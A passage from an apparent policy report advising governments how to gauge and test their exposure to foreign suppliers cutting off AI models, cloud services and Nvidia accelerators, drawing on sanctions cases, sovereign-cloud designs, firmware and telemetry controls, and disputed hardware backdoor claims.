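A supplier can also refuse customers without any government order. In June 2024 OpenAI emailed developers in China that from 9 July it would block API traffic from countries outside its list of supported places. China had never been on the list, but many developers there had used the service anyway. They had about two weeks to move, and Chinese AI companies competed to take them on. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, said that its offer to customers in China had not changed. Customers cut off by one company's policy may therefore still be able to get the same models from another seller, which was not possible under the June 2026 order.

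Anthropic went further in September 2025 by considering ownership as well as location. It barred companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in places it does not serve, such as China, wherever those companies operate. Its stated reason was that their home governments could compel them to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. The November 2026 chip rule applies a similar test when it refers to a customer's ultimate parent.

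Most importing states are on the suppliers' lists of supported countries, so these policies are more likely to affect their contractors than the states themselves. Suppose a health ministry in a supported country hires a local software firm to run its appointment assistant, and a Chinese group then buys 60 per cent of the firm. Under a rule like Anthropic's, the firm would lose access to the model and the assistant would stop working, even though nobody had made a decision about the ministry.

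### A safety measure or a proof of dependency

Some observers see the June episode mainly as an improvised response to a safety problem. Mayer Brown writes that Commerce used the tools it had, which leaves room for more tailored controls later. Rozenshtein calls for Congress to create a proper licensing process with standards, and notes that the administration had reason to settle quickly because a long ban could have shaken confidence in American AI. On this reading, a better process would make a repeat less likely. But the Pentagon was already in a separate dispute with Anthropic, and the Defense Secretary publicly celebrated the order, which complicates this interpretation.

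Woodward and Rogoyski instead argue that access to the best models is now a privilege that the producing state grants and can withdraw within days. They call the resulting exposure prospective, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic security failings, many of which a country can fix without a frontier model. They expect the exposure to grow as cyber defence comes to rely on frontier models.

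A commentary from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington shows that the two readings are compatible. It argues that the government overstated the danger and that the ban did nothing about the real causes of cyber risk, such as the exploitable flaws in much commercial software. But it still considers it justified to doubt the United States as a partner and American companies as suppliers.

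The disagreement over the government's motive affects only one number in an exposure estimate, the likelihood of a repeat. Survival time was under five hours from the letter, whether Lutnick acted from caution, irritation or both. Improvisation arguably made things worse for customers, since a formal process would probably have included notice.

The withdrawal affected only two models, three days after their release, so few public services can have come to depend on them. Anthropic's older models and those of every other developer kept working. If the order had covered all of Anthropic's models, or all frontier models from American companies, a state with several American suppliers might have had nothing to switch to. The June case shows that an order can disable hosted models, and how quickly, but it is weak evidence of how much damage a wider order would do.

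### What to check in the contract

The inventory should already name the model that each service calls, but software settings can change which model it uses. Greenberg Traurig advises customers to check model names, aliases (labels such as "latest" that the supplier can point at a new model), routing rules and fallback settings. A service set to adopt the newest model automatically could have moved to Fable 5 on 9 June and failed on 12 June. Officials should set important services to use a named version and switch versions only after testing. This guards against unexpected upgrades, but the supplier can still withdraw that version.

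Woodward and Rogoyski observe that the customers who lost access in June had no contractual remedy. A promise of uninterrupted service is worth little against a government order, because no wording will make a supplier break its own country's law. In the suspension clause, a buyer can reasonably ask the supplier to give notice as soon as it receives an order, where the law allows, to refund unused fees, and to keep stored data available for download during a suspension. Only the supplier state can give a stronger assurance, and several allied governments have begun to seek one.

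The ministry should approve a substitute model in advance, either in the contract or in its own rules. In June, Fable 5 users got an error message telling them to switch to Opus 4.8, but a public body may need to check data-protection rules, repeat its accuracy tests or consult a regulator before it can switch. Those steps can take longer than 18 days. A substitute from the same supplier is enough if only one model is withdrawn. If an order applies to the whole company, the state needs a second supplier. If it applies to American companies in general, the state needs a supplier outside American jurisdiction or a model it runs itself.

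If the ministry buys through a cloud platform or a software vendor, it has to ask that intermediary the same questions. It should find out who would tell it about a suspension, whether the intermediary could reroute requests to another model without asking, and whether the intermediary's customers would regain access at the same time as the developer's direct customers.

The supplier's eligibility terms list the places it serves and may set an ownership threshold. The ministry should compare both with the nationality of its staff and the owners of its contractors. It should also ask what identity checks the supplier plans to introduce, since these would let the supplier cut off some users and keep serving others.

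Officials also need to know what data the supplier keeps and who may see it. Anthropic requires Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and it has promised to tell the American government about significant patterns of misuse. A foreign ministry whose security team uses the model to test the ministry's own networks could appear to be misusing it. The ministry should ask in writing whether its prompts could be included in such a report, and whether Anthropic would tell the ministry if they were.

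A supplier can change a model's filters overnight, so the contract should require notice of changes that affect what the model will answer. The ministry can also check for such changes itself by running the same test questions every day. A probe like Willison's, which sends one short request a minute, costs very little and would alert a duty officer even at four in the morning.

The ministry can test whether these arrangements work by blocking its own connection to the model for a working day, without changing the contract. It can record which services stop, which switch over and how good the substitute's answers are, then enter the date of the test in the inventory.

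## Checking cloud and software services

A supplier can disable a hosted model by cutting one connection, but cloud and software services depend on their suppliers through several connections, which fail at different speeds. For example, a ministry's machines may still be running on the second day of a cut-off, but by the tenth the ministry may be unable to restart them.

### How a cloud customer loses service

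The bluntest way for a supplier to cut off service is to suspend the customer's account. Administrators then cannot start, stop or change anything, and the supplier may also halt running machines and block access to stored data. The timing depends on the supplier's policy and the order it is following, so officials should enter a survival time of zero unless the contract guarantees longer.

Losing a foreign login service can do nearly as much damage, as in the tax authority example. The service confirms each sign-in with a token, a short-lived electronic pass. Microsoft's login service issues access tokens that last 60 to 90 minutes by default. Once a token expires, staff are locked out of any program that needs a new one, although programs that manage their own sessions can keep working longer.

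The effect of revoking an encryption key is harder to predict. Cloud providers usually encrypt stored data with one key, then encrypt that key with a master key held by a separate service. If someone revokes access to the master key, the data stays in place but becomes unreadable, and how soon this happens depends on the service. An Amazon virtual machine keeps the key for its attached disk in memory, so it keeps running until someone stops it, and then it can't restart. A Microsoft Azure SQL database whose customer manages the master key starts refusing connections within about ten minutes.

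Certificates, which prove to a browser or program that it has reached the right server, expire on a known date. Industry rules have limited new public certificates to 200 days since March 2026, and the limit will fall to 47 days in March 2029. If an issuer refuses to renew a service's certificate, the service has at most 200 days to get one from another issuer. The issuer can also revoke a certificate before it expires.

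Stopped updates take longest to matter, because the software keeps working while its security flaws go unrepaired.

### When the control plane is abroad

Hosting a service in a domestic data centre protects it from few of these failures if the service's control plane is in another country. In Amazon's ordinary commercial cloud, each region checks permissions locally, but changes to permissions go through Virginia. When a fault hit Amazon's Virginia region on 20 October 2025, customers on other continents had trouble changing permissions. Google had a wider failure on 12 June 2025, when it sent a faulty policy record to all its regions within seconds and crashed the software that checks customers' requests. Machines already running mostly kept going, but for hours many customers could not manage them.

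Both failures were accidents. A deliberate cut-off could travel by the same routes, and engineers would not be working to reverse it.

Equipment inside the customer's building can have the same weakness. Amazon's Outposts server racks rely on a connection to one of the company's cloud regions. Azure Local, in its ordinary connected form, must synchronise with Microsoft's cloud at least once every 30 days. Otherwise, existing virtual machines keep running but nobody can create new ones.

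In February 2026, the chair of the British Parliament's Business and Trade Committee told Microsoft that data centres in Virginia run services critical to the British state, and asked how Britain could reduce the risk (*Oral evidence*, 2026). Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, first replied that companies needed to build more infrastructure in Britain. That would help if a cable were severed, but it would do little if the company that controls the accounts were ordered to cut off access.

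### Four suspensions

Four cases show how such cut-offs have happened.

| Case | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe customers in Venezuela, October 2019 | US Executive Order 13884, of 5 August 2019 | About three weeks' notice, then up to a week for those who lost access |
| Email of the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), 2025 | US sanctions under an executive order of 6 February 2025 | No reported end |
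| Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, July 2025 | EU sanctions of 18 July 2025 | Between 2 and 12 days |
| A unit of Israel's defence ministry, September 2025 | Microsoft's terms of service | No reported end |

Adobe announced that it would deactivate Venezuelan accounts because the American order banned almost all dealings with the country. Engadget (2019) reports a debate over whether the company had read the order too broadly, since it targeted the Venezuelan government and not ordinary citizens. Adobe first said that the order prohibited refunds, according to The Next Web (2019), but in a statement published by PetaPixel (2019) a day later, it promised them to customers who had bought directly from the company.

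At the end of October, Adobe obtained a licence from the American government to continue service. It then promised to restore lost access within a week and added 90 free days. Its enterprise licences were unaffected, so the case is weaker evidence about government contracts than about individual subscriptions. It does show how much the way software is sold matters, because Adobe had stopped selling permanent licences and customers had no current version they could keep.

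In May 2025, staff at the International Criminal Court (ICC) told the Associated Press that Microsoft had cancelled the email address of Karim Khan, the court's chief prosecutor, who moved to the Swiss provider Proton Mail. The report circulated on Nexa (2025), an Italian mailing list. Microsoft confirmed a "disconnection" of the sanctioned official but said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court.

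Who disconnected Khan is still in dispute. Milward told the British MPs that the decision was the court's. When one of them objected that Microsoft had been obliged to follow the sanctions, he answered "We did", then repeated that the court could switch its own users on and off. According to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, Microsoft later apologised to the committee and asked it to correct an inaccuracy in the evidence, but still maintained that the court had decided who had access. Both versions could be true if the court's administrators disconnected Khan because they expected that Microsoft would otherwise have to. If a supplier state sanctioned a minister, the ministry's own staff might likewise have to close the minister's account to protect everyone else's.

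On 9 October 2026 the United States extended its sanctions to the International Criminal Court itself. Quell (2026), in *‘Piece by piece’*, describes the measure as cutting the court off from technology companies and giving American businesses six months to end their ties. The restrictions on software are milder. Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) reports a 180-day licence for activities that keep the court operating, which would run until early April 2027, and a separate exemption for information technology. According to its title, as reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026), that exemption covers "Telecommunications and Enterprise Software". It has no end date, according to Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of a Dutch newspaper report. The US Treasury can still amend or revoke it.

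Two weeks before the sanctions, Azernews' *Microsoft ends cooperation with ICC* (2026) reported a defence lawyer's claim that Microsoft had already stopped working with the court. Microsoft has not confirmed this, and officials should not count it as a case of a provider withdrawing service.

The EU sanctioned Nayara, a refiner with Indian customers, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13 per cent of it. Microsoft, Nayara's American supplier, then suspended its services, and Nayara complained that it had lost access to its own data despite holding fully paid-up licences. According to S&P Global, Nayara has about 8 per cent of India's refining capacity and 7 per cent of the country's filling stations.

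Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, which issued notice on Monday 28 July. Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the scheduled hearing (WorldECR, 2025). It is less clear when the suspension began. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* dates it to that same Monday, while other reports say only that it followed the sanctions. Nayara said afterwards that its data was intact and its business undisturbed, according to Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025). The refinery did cut production that month, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts.

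Microsoft suspended some Israeli subscriptions in 2025 without an order from any government. On 6 August the *Guardian* reported allegations that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. On 25 September Microsoft's president told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of the report, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled the subscriptions under terms that prohibit mass surveillance, but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. Smith says the company based the decision on its own business records and did not open the customer's files. Customer-held encryption keys would therefore not have prevented the suspension.

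### Legal duty, caution and company choice

Only the Israeli case was plainly a company's choice. Khan's disconnection followed from sanctions that named him. The Adobe and Nayara cases fall in between, because the company in each acted on a sanctions measure whose scope was debatable. A supplier at risk of prosecution will tend to stop service first and seek clarification afterwards, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

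If the law clearly requires a cut-off, the importing state has to deal with the government behind the order, as with hosted models. If the supplier is being cautious, a licence or a domestic court may restore the service quickly. Nayara regained access while still under EU sanctions, which suggests that Microsoft had some discretion. A supplier acting at its own discretion can at least agree by contract to give warning and explain its reasons. It may also promise to challenge government orders in court, though the value of that promise depends on whether the service stays available during the case.

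Sanctions rarely target a whole government, but they do target individual officials, state banks and companies with sanctioned shareholders. The state should therefore check whether any contractor in the inventory, or any of its shareholders, is on the sanctions list of a jurisdiction whose laws bind the supplier. For an American supplier with large European operations, that includes the EU's list.

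### Orders to stop and orders to disclose

The Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act of 2018 requires a provider under American jurisdiction to disclose data in its possession, custody or control, wherever the data is stored, in response to a valid warrant or similar order. It settled a dispute over emails that Microsoft kept in Ireland and did not want to hand to American investigators. Discussions of cloud sovereignty often cite the act as the law that would let Washington cut off a foreign customer's service, but it does not grant that power. The service continues after a disclosure, and the customer may never learn that data was disclosed.

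US sanctions, by contrast, forbid American companies to deal with the named party. This can end a service overnight, but does not in itself entitle anyone to read the customer's files. Disclosure and suspension correspond roughly to the panopticon and chokepoint effects described earlier, and they require different defences. Customer-held encryption keys can make disclosed files unreadable, but they cannot prevent an account from being suspended. A second supplier under another jurisdiction keeps the service running, but may leave the first supplier's copy of the data as exposed as before.

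Suppliers also sometimes blur the risks of disclosure and disablement. When asked about American chokepoints, Milward replied in part that customers could add their own encryption, which protects against disclosure but doesn't prevent a service from being cut off.

Encryption protects data less in an AI service than in an archive, because a model normally has to process text in unencrypted form, for example to answer a taxpayer's question. Some newer chips reduce this exposure by keeping data encrypted in memory while they process it, but the customer then has to trust the chip's maker.

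### What a sovereign cloud changes

The term "sovereign cloud" covers products that would behave very differently from one another in a cut-off. Microsoft, Amazon and Google each sell at least one, and several European companies run American software under their own management. The last column of this table matters most for survival time.

| Design | Who holds the keys | Who employs the staff | Who controls updates | If the parent company stops cooperating |
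|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud region with extra controls (Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud) | The customer, if it chooses | Microsoft, with European oversight of engineers' access | Microsoft | Stops when Microsoft suspends the account |
| Separate cloud under American ownership (AWS European Sovereign Cloud) | The customer or Amazon's European subsidiary | Amazon, using EU residents | Amazon's European staff install software that the parent develops | Amazon says it can run indefinitely without outside connections |
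| Local company running American software (S3NS with Google, Bleu with Microsoft) | The customer or the local company | The local company | The American company writes them and the local company installs them | Keeps running without new patches |
| Disconnected installation (Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped, Azure Local in disconnected form) | The customer | The customer or its contractor | The customer brings them in | Runs until a licence, a part or an unpatched flaw gives out |
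| Local company running open-source software | The customer or the local company | The local company | The local company | No parent to lose, though chips and some software are still imported |

Extra controls on an ordinary cloud region mainly protect against data disclosure. Stanciuc (2026), in *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud*, reports that a European partner will oversee Microsoft engineers' access to customers' systems. This oversight would make it harder for an engineer to look at a ministry's data unnoticed, but it gives the partner no way to keep the service running if Microsoft withdraws it.

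Amazon's separate cloud, which opened in Germany in January 2026, goes further. It has its own login and billing systems, and selected staff living in the EU have access to a copy of the source code needed to maintain it. These measures offer serious protection against a broken connection with the United States. An order to the parent company is harder to guard against, because the parent still owns the subsidiary and writes most of its software. Nobody has had occasion to find out whether the European managers would refuse an instruction from the parent, or how long they could keep the service going alone.

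S3NS, which the French defence company Thales controls, and Bleu, which belongs to Orange and Capgemini, put a European company between the customer and the American supplier. Washington cannot give them orders as easily as it can Google or Microsoft. Their risk is that the supplier withholds updates, so a buyer should ask how many months without updates the operator has planned for, and how it would deal with a serious flaw during that time.

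Disconnected installations offer the most protection against a command from outside. Microsoft now sells more of its AI products in this form. Stanciuc reports that these include Foundry Local, which runs AI models on customers' own hardware, and Singal (2026), in *Microsoft expands sovereign cloud offerings as data control concerns grow*, also notes that Microsoft supports disconnected environments. Milward was more guarded before the MPs, saying that Azure Local could run disconnected "over a period of time for certain types of workload". Buyers should ask how long that period is and whether their own workload qualifies. They also need staff who can run the installation, since nobody at Microsoft or Google will be able to reach it.

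Local ownership gives only limited protection against American sanctions. In September 2026 ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the ICC for fear of those sanctions, according to CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026), a report in the Russian trade press. A Dutch company can still need American banks, software and customers, and sanctions threaten its access to all of them. A local supplier may therefore drop a customer targeted by the United States sooner than a large American supplier with lawyers and a licence would.

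CNews' *Больше никакой Америки. Международный уголовный суд полностью отказывается от ИТ-сервисов из США* (2026) reports that the ICC has nevertheless decided to drop every system owned by a company under American jurisdiction. An expert quoted in the University of Reading's *ICC stops use of Microsoft expert comment* warned that the announced change of office software might not end the court's ties to Microsoft, because its evidence platform, Project Harmony, also operates in partnership with the company.

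### The disconnection test

Cutting a system's outside connections and seeing what stops is a more reliable way to find its dependencies than reading the supplier's description. For a system on the ministry's own premises, officials should build a copy with the same settings, record every outside address it contacts over several weeks, and then block all of them at the firewall. The block has to include login, licensing, key management, updates and the directory that turns server names into addresses. Leaving even one of these open, usually so that staff can monitor the test, can hide a critical dependency.

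A disconnected system that nobody uses may run for months and prove very little, so the team has to make it do what a real service does.

| Time after the cut | What to do | What may fail |
|---|---|---|
| First two hours | Sign in as a new user and as an administrator | Foreign login service |
| Day 1 | Stop every machine, start it again and reload the AI model | Master keys, or weights and software fetched from abroad |
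| Day 7 | Restore a backup onto an empty server | Installation files and licence activation |
| Day 31 | Repeat all of the above and create a new virtual machine | Monthly licence and synchronisation checks |
| On a second copy, with the clock set 201 days ahead | Open the service as a member of the public would | Expired certificates and licences |

For each failure, the team should write down the time, what stopped, who noticed, and whether anyone could repair it without the supplier. The survival time to enter in the inventory is the time until the first failure that stops the service from doing its job and that staff cannot repair.

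A service inside the supplier's own data centre needs a different test, because the customer cannot disconnect the supplier from the supplier's own machines. The team should act as though it had lost the account. It removes its own administrators' access, forbids the use of anything stored in that cloud, and tries to rebuild the service elsewhere from copies it already holds. It should expect an outage as long as the rebuild takes. Only the supplier can say whether the tax authority's letter-sorting service would last the four days assumed earlier, so the authority should ask for a written answer and assume zero days until it has one.

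Blocking the connection also blocks any command the supplier might send through it. The trial therefore tests how a system copes with refused service and withheld updates, but does not test how it responds to a stop command that arrives while it is still connected. To cover that case, the team should list which of the supplier's accounts and update tools can shut down or alter the system, remove any that are not needed, and rehearse disconnecting quickly. The team should also take care when reconnecting at the end of the trial, because updates and licence checks that have piled up may all run at once.

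## Checking accelerators already installed

A chipmaker has less control over an accelerator in a ministry's own server room than a cloud company has over a customer's account. Nvidia documents no function for remotely switching off a customer's data-centre chip. But the chip eventually needs things that Nvidia supplies, and only Nvidia can sign new firmware for it. Officials therefore have to work out what would happen if each of those supplies stopped, and how confidently they can rule out an undocumented shutdown command.

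### What the maker still supplies

Nvidia is the obvious example because its chips dominate the market. Other makers' arrangements differ in detail.

| What Nvidia supplies | If Nvidia withholds it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware | The chip keeps starting with the version it has | Freezes the software |
| Drivers and programming tools | Installed versions keep working | Freezes the software |
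| Licences for paid software | Virtual GPUs slow down, and support ends | Degrades some uses |
| Attestation | The chip keeps computing, but a service that requires a fresh check may not start | Stops some services |
| Telemetry portal | Staff lose a dashboard | None on the chip |
| Repairs and spare units | Failed accelerators stay out of use | Shrinks the cluster over years |

When an accelerator starts, it checks the signature on its firmware before running it, a process called secure boot. The check uses keys built into the hardware and needs no connection to Nvidia, so a cut-off does not prevent a restart. Secure boot protects the owner against tampered firmware, but it also prevents them from repairing a firmware flaw without Nvidia. Some updates block a return to older versions, so staff may be unable to undo a bad one.

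Drivers become outdated slowly. Nvidia's programming tools supported the V100, an accelerator from 2017, until CUDA 13 dropped it in August 2025. Since 2022 Nvidia has published the source code for the part of its Linux driver that runs in the core of the operating system. Outsiders could keep that part working, but not the closed firmware or most of the programming tools. The first problem would probably be an unpatched security flaw or a new model that needs newer software.

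Licences matter mainly where a data centre uses Nvidia's software to split one accelerator into several virtual ones. According to Nvidia's documentation, a virtual GPU without a licence starts at full capability and then loses performance. A customer can run the licence server on its own premises and so avoid needing a constant outside connection, but the licences still expire with the subscription. A program that uses the whole chip through the ordinary driver needs no licence server, so running important services this way is a cheap precaution.

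Attestation is a chip's cryptographic proof of its identity and the software it is running. In the version Nvidia describes, the chip signs measurements of its firmware, and an Nvidia server compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. Neither result stops the chip. But a ministry may, for security, have set up a service so that its encryption keys are released only after a pass, and that service could not restart if Nvidia denied it access to the server. The ministry can run the comparison itself if it has saved the reference values and certificates beforehand.

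Telemetry, the readings a machine sends about its own condition, is the easiest supply to do without. TechSpot notes that Nvidia's older diagnostic tool still works locally, without the hosted portal.

Failure data from Meta can be used to estimate how long a cluster would last without repairs. Meta reported that faulty GPUs and GPU memory caused 220 interruptions during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100s. If every fault had destroyed an accelerator, the failure rate would have been about 9 per cent a year. At that rate, a cluster of 1,000 accelerators with no spares would fall below the 700 it needed in a little under four years. At half that rate, it would take nearly eight. The lower rate may be more realistic for a public service, since many faults clear after a restart and inference usually strains hardware less than training does. A ministry with a single server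 of eight accelerators cannot rely on these averages, because one failed circuit board could stop all eight.

Withholding these supplies is different from sending a command, but a maker can either withhold an update or use it to send a command. A maker that wanted to disable chips, or whose government ordered it to, could sign firmware that did so. In most data centres the owner's staff decide when to install firmware, so they can try it on one machine and wait before installing it on the rest.

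The server around the accelerator may be easier to compromise than the accelerator itself, and an inspection that covers only the accelerator would miss flaws in the server. Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart the machine or replace its firmware remotely. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in widely used controller software that let an attacker take control without a password and potentially wreck the server. By June the American cybersecurity agency had listed the flaw as actively exploited.

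### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is a monitoring service for data-centre accelerators. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server, and the agent sends readings to a portal that Nvidia hosts. The agent's documentation (Nvidia, 2026) lists readings of each GPU's power use, temperature, clock speed, utilisation, memory and errors, and of the server's processor, disk and network activity. It does not list the text that a model reads or writes, but utilisation figures could still show when a ministry's analysts were unusually busy.

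The service can also attest each chip daily or on demand, but only in Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It can monitor but not attest chips from the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

Installing the software was optional when Nvidia announced it in December 2025. Nvidia said then that the agent sends read-only data and cannot modify a GPU's configuration or operation, and that the company would publish the agent's source code. The claim that Nvidia's servers cannot write back to the chip rests on these statements. The argument is good for the agent itself, because an operator can read the code, build the program from it and watch what it sends. But a later version could do more, so operators should install only versions that someone has reviewed. The agent's code also does not show what the chip's closed firmware can do.

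The service became generally available in May 2026, free of charge. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reports that by early November Nvidia required computing providers in Southeast Asia to register with it to become official partners. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "non-US Neocloud providers". A neocloud is a company that specialises in renting out accelerators and is usually much smaller than Amazon or Microsoft.

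Nvidia says its location-tracking tool is meant to combat smuggling. Customers can use it to prove the identity and location of their chips when BIS, the American export-control bureau, audits them. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool estimates location from server telemetry and communication delays. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far, and Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

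Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out that Nvidia gave no start date in its announcement and did not say which chips the requirement covers or what happens to a provider that refuses. Nvidia also did not say whether BIS will receive data outside audits.

Most providers will probably comply whatever the penalty. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes a sales executive at a reseller with a hub in Malaysia who would gladly promise to install the tool if that helped customers get GPUs approved. The executive supported measures against smugglers but worried about delays for customers who had already passed screening.

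A reporting tool can give Nvidia leverage even if the tool cannot write to the chip. If the readings suggested that accelerators had moved, or if a provider stopped reporting, Nvidia could refuse the provider's next order. The announced requirement does not cover a ministry's own cluster, but it does cover accelerators the ministry rents from a domestic neocloud. A ministry that rents should ask the provider which readings about the rented machines leave the country, and whether the provider would lose supplies if it withheld them.

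### The remote-access rules

In the same announcement, Nvidia said it would apply worldwide the Commerce Department's November 2026 rules on renting computing power to Chinese companies. The rules are meant to close a gap that let companies in China rent, in third countries, the advanced accelerators they are barred from buying. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warns that such computing power could help develop weapons or plan cyberattacks.

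The rules also apply to chips that a data centre lawfully bought years ago. If the data centre's owner later rents more than the permitted amount to companies with a Chinese parent, the owner needs an American licence for that change of use. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, are exempt.

The threshold is roughly 760 H100s but only about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, so operators that modernise will reach it with fewer chips. Splitting the chips between buildings may not avoid the limit, because the rule counts data centres together if they are networked to work as one, as Morrison Foerster explains.

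The rule does not provide for switching off installed accelerators. Data centres that already exceed the limit and continue operating without a licence "face future export restrictions", which would prevent them from replacing or adding accelerators. The bureau also says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and that its responses could include import restrictions and new chip licensing requirements. A state could therefore lose supplies for its own research cluster because of what a private data centre operator on its territory had rented out.

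The rule's separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also covers transfers of advanced chips within each country. Unless an exception applies, a Brazilian ministry may need a licence to receive a spare accelerator from a Brazilian university. Within a week of the rule taking effect, server makers including Dell and Supermicro had reportedly been told to suspend shipments to all of these countries except Brazil, according to *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026). Clusters already there could keep running, but their owners could not count on spare parts.

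The rule is interim and open to comment until 19 January 2027, so it may change. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule written outside the bureau. Nvidia wants Congress to authorise the rules through legislation, which suggests doubt about their current legal basis. As in June, though, the supplier is complying before the doubt is settled.

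### The H20 dispute

The best-known accusation of a hidden switch in an accelerator concerns Nvidia's H20, a less powerful chip designed for China. In mid-July 2025 Nvidia said that the American government would let it resume sales. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" security risks in the H20 and submit supporting documents. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system that bypasses its normal controls.

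The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, which the proposed Chip Security Act would require. It also said that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

Nvidia denied this at once and published a longer statement on 5 August. The company said that its products contain no kill switch or backdoor and should never contain one, because hackers could use it too (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). It also rejected a comparison with the remote-wipe function on a phone, which is optional software under the owner's control.

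Beijing then discouraged purchases. Bloomberg reported in August that the authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. The *Financial Times* reported that in September the regulator told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. Reuters reported in November that new state-funded data centres had to use Chinese chips, and that projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips already installed.

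Neither side published evidence that would settle the matter. The regulator summoned Nvidia without publishing a firmware sample, a recording of network traffic or an image of a suspicious circuit. Nvidia denied the allegation and argued sensibly against building such functions, but it did not release firmware source code or an independent audit of the chip. Both sides also had commercial interests, as Nvidia wanted to protect its market and China wanted to promote its own chip industry.

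Nvidia's position seems more likely to be right. If anyone discovered a switch, the company would lose sales everywhere, and China has skilled laboratories and plenty of H20s to examine. This makes an easily discovered switch improbable, but it is much weaker evidence against a well-hidden one.

### What a test found in Norwegian buses

In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, showed what a careful inspection can achieve. It drove a new electric bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch maker VDL into a mountain, where outside signals could not interfere, and examined how they communicated.

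Ruter found that Yutong could reach the bus through a mobile connection using a Romanian SIM card, to update software and diagnose faults. That access included the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that the maker could, in theory, stop the bus or make it unusable. The Dutch bus could not receive software updates over the air. The cameras on the Chinese bus were not connected to the internet.

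Ruter found no purpose-built kill switch in the buses and no sign that Yutong had misused its access. Yutong said it obeyed local law and used the data for maintenance and improvement. The risk came from an ordinary update service that gave the maker more power over the buses than the operator had realised. Signed accelerator firmware raises the same concern, but an accelerator usually has no SIM card and can be reached only through the owner's network.

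The test also showed that staff can take the bus offline by removing its SIM card. Ruter then planned stricter purchasing requirements and a way to delay incoming signals so that it could examine updates before they reached the bus. A data centre can also examine updates before installation if it keeps its own store of them and installs only from that store.

### The solar inverter reports

The evidence is weaker for a more alarming claim about Chinese equipment. In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts who take apart grid equipment had found communication devices missing from the product documents in some Chinese solar inverters, which convert the output of solar panels for the grid. They had also found undocumented devices, including cellular radios, in some batteries. Such a radio could bypass an electricity company's firewall.

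Reuters relied on two unnamed people who did not name the manufacturers, and it could not establish how many devices the experts had examined. Other laboratories could not repeat the finding without a model number or a published teardown. The US Department of Energy said undocumented functions might not be malicious. A manufacturer could have used a standard part that included a radio it never meant to use. The report is a reason to open a few units and check, but it does not establish that anyone planted the devices to disable the grid.

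The same article reported that someone in China disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere in November 2024, during a commercial dispute between two suppliers, Sol-Ark and Deye. This did not require a hidden radio. Inspectors should therefore examine the documented connections first, since suppliers can use those most easily.

### Inspecting an accelerator

Network monitoring is the cheapest inspection method. Staff can reuse the record of outside addresses from the disconnection test, if it includes traffic from the management controllers, and account for every destination. The record shows only connections made while staff were recording, so it does not reveal a function that waits for a signal. Encryption may also conceal what the equipment sends. Monitoring misses any radio that bypasses the network, which staff would have to find with a radio scanner or by opening the server.

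Comparing the installed firmware with Nvidia's reference values shows whether someone tampered with it after Nvidia signed it, but not whether Nvidia itself put in something unwelcome, because the reference values come from Nvidia. To find that out, specialists have to work out what the code does without the source, and parts of it may be encrypted. Their conclusions apply only to the version they studied, so they have to check again after each update.

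Some functions could be built into the circuits themselves. A laboratory can look for them by stripping the chip layer by layer and photographing it with an electron microscope. In a 2023 study, Puschner and colleagues compared such images with the original design files for four chips and found 37 of 40 deliberate changes. The three they missed were all in the chip with the smallest features, made with a 28-nanometre process. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and is made with a far finer process. An importing state would also lack the design files, and could not tell an unwanted circuit from one that Nvidia always intended. The method destroys the chip it examines, so the state would have to assume that its other chips are identical.

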